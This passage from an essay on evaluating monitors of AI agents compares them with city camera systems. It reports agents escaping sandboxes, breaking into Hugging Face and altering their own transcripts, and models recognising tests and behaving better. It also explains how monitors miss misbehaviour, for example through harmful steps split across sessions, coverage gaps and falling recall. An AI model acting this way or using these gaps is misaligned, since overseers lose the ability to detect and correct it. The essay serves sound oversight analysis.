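People receive about 181 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 30 hours a day, which requires roughly four full-time reviewers. Without the middle stages, people would receive about 100,000 a day. But the company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 95% of unauthorized actions, even though only 81% reach a person.

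The result depends heavily on how independent the layers' mistakes are. If the investigating agent has the same weaknesses as the reviewing model, it might keep half of that model's false alerts instead of 5%. Reviewers would then receive about 1,080 alerts a day, which would take 180 hours to check.

Precision would also fall if the agents behaved better. If they took only ten unauthorized actions a day, reviewers would receive about eight correct alerts and still about 100 false ones, so precision would fall from 45% to about 8%. A company that judged its monitor by precision alone might think the monitor had become worse.

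Test scores can hide a high share of false alerts, as they do for cameras. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, assesses how well one model can judge another's behavior, and the Astra system card summarizes such tests with a score that multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases the monitor does not flag. The invented first check would score 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94 out of 1, although 99.9% of its alerts are false. OpenAI also reports results for some tests with as few as three cases of the behavior in question. A monitor that detected all three could still have a miss rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence.

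### Coverage, definitions and new kinds of failure

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its current monitor, which wasn't running there, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

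Henry concludes that the incident supports monitoring rather than showing that it fails. That seems right about the cause, but OpenAI's estimate refers to the monitor it had when it wrote the report, which it could have improved after learning how the incident unfolded. The gap in coverage resembles the one at Antioch High School. It also shows why the 99.9% figure from March was less reassuring than it sounded, because that figure covered internal coding traffic and the agents in July were taking a test. By September, OpenAI was monitoring all its internal evaluations and reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, as well as employees' coding traffic.

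Unclear definitions also make monitors hard to evaluate. One of OpenAI's tests asks whether a model got the user's approval before taking certain actions. OpenAI reviewed the apparent misses and found that most occurred because the monitor and the grader, which supplies the correct answers, applied different definitions. In one case, it was unclear whether saving a draft counted as the action that needed approval. Elsewhere, the monitor flagged work in which the model had tried a shortcut and then undone it. The case of the suitcase whose owner was standing just outside the picture raised a similar problem.

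Designers of a misuse monitor also have to decide how much activity counts as one case. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps from several sessions and accounts into something harmful. A monitor that examined each conversation separately could classify all of them correctly and still miss the attack.

New models can behave in ways that earlier tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. A city would follow the same sequence after a bad silent run. Further changes may be harder to detect. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine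 how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

### What is easier with software

Developers can run a new monitor on old transcripts and compare its alerts with the previous version's, without waiting for another month of events. Cities can sometimes do this, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its face-matching video, but someone has to film suitable footage and keep it. A developer's ordinary records already contain the agent's commands and their results, but they aren't always complete or trustworthy. In the Hugging Face case, the research organization METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, according to Henry.

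A second model can also check every alert and a sample of the transcripts that triggered no alert. It can read 10,000 transcripts without using any reviewer time, which makes larger audits practical, but its labels can still be wrong. People still need to check a random sample of its decisions, including cases where both models agree that nothing happened, because both could have made the same mistake.

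Developers can also question the system they are monitoring, whereas a camera operator who sees an unattended suitcase would have to send someone to ask whose it is. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's answers improved the monitor's judgments.

Searching for failures that nobody has defined is also easier. In January 2026, OpenAI described using reasoning models to find conversations in which users' reactions suggested that something had gone wrong, even if the users hadn't realized it. Station video also shows people's reactions, but a monitor programmed to count people or find bags doesn't detect them.

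### When the system being watched can recognize a test

People, unlike puddles, can behave differently during an evaluation. For example, someone wanted by the police may avoid a street with a facial recognition van. An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this as a limit on what its tests can show about behavior elsewhere.

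Staged events are less reliable for testing AI monitors than they are in a station, because the AI system being watched may have learned from earlier tests. The passengers who fell at Willesden Green had not learned anything from TfL's rehearsals. Developers can reduce the problem by basing tests on real work, as OpenAI did when it used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to simulate how Astra would behave. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

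OpenAI treats this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and its other alignment tests support that. However, OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. If the monitor's recall had fallen from 90% to 45%, correct flags would have halved even if behavior had not improved. There is no evidence that recall fell that far, but comparing flags can't distinguish better behavior from lower recall. To tell them apart, people would have to examine a sample of unflagged transcripts from both models. A city has the same problem when its alerts fall after it changes a threshold, although in OpenAI's case the monitor could have stayed the same while the model it watched changed.

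### Are the city cases too different?

A developer could reasonably object that street cameras are a poor guide to AI monitors. Many of the city systems' errors, such as misreading plates and mistaking headlights for fire, came from poor images, and monitors that read transcripts don't have to deal with glare or badly placed lenses. These monitors are also far more capable than the small models in most control rooms, and a company can update all of them in an afternoon. On this view, developers would learn more from fraud detection or computer security, where the data is already digital and the opponents adapt.

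The objection is right about error rates. Roseville's 71% and the Met's 99.5% are a poor basis for predicting how an AI monitor will perform. The city cases also provide little evidence about a monitored system that knows it is being watched. Computer security, the field Axelsson's calculation about false alarms came from, is a closer match in both respects.

But many of the city failures had little to do with analyzing images. An AI monitor could rely on an outdated list of what each agent is allowed to access, as Los Angeles's plate readers relied on outdated records of stolen cars. A company could also have too few reviewers for its alerts, as Oakland had too few officers. The Hugging Face incident was also a failure of coverage, even though it happened at one of the companies best able to build a good monitor.

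Cities also have more experience of outside scrutiny than AI companies do. New York's Comptroller and the Los Angeles Inspector General obtained police records and published results that the departments had not. OpenAI reports misalignment voluntarily, under a framework it launched in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Such reports can explain how particular failures happened, but OpenAI chooses which ones to publish, so outsiders can't use them to calculate how often its models misbehave or how often its monitors miss the misbehavior.
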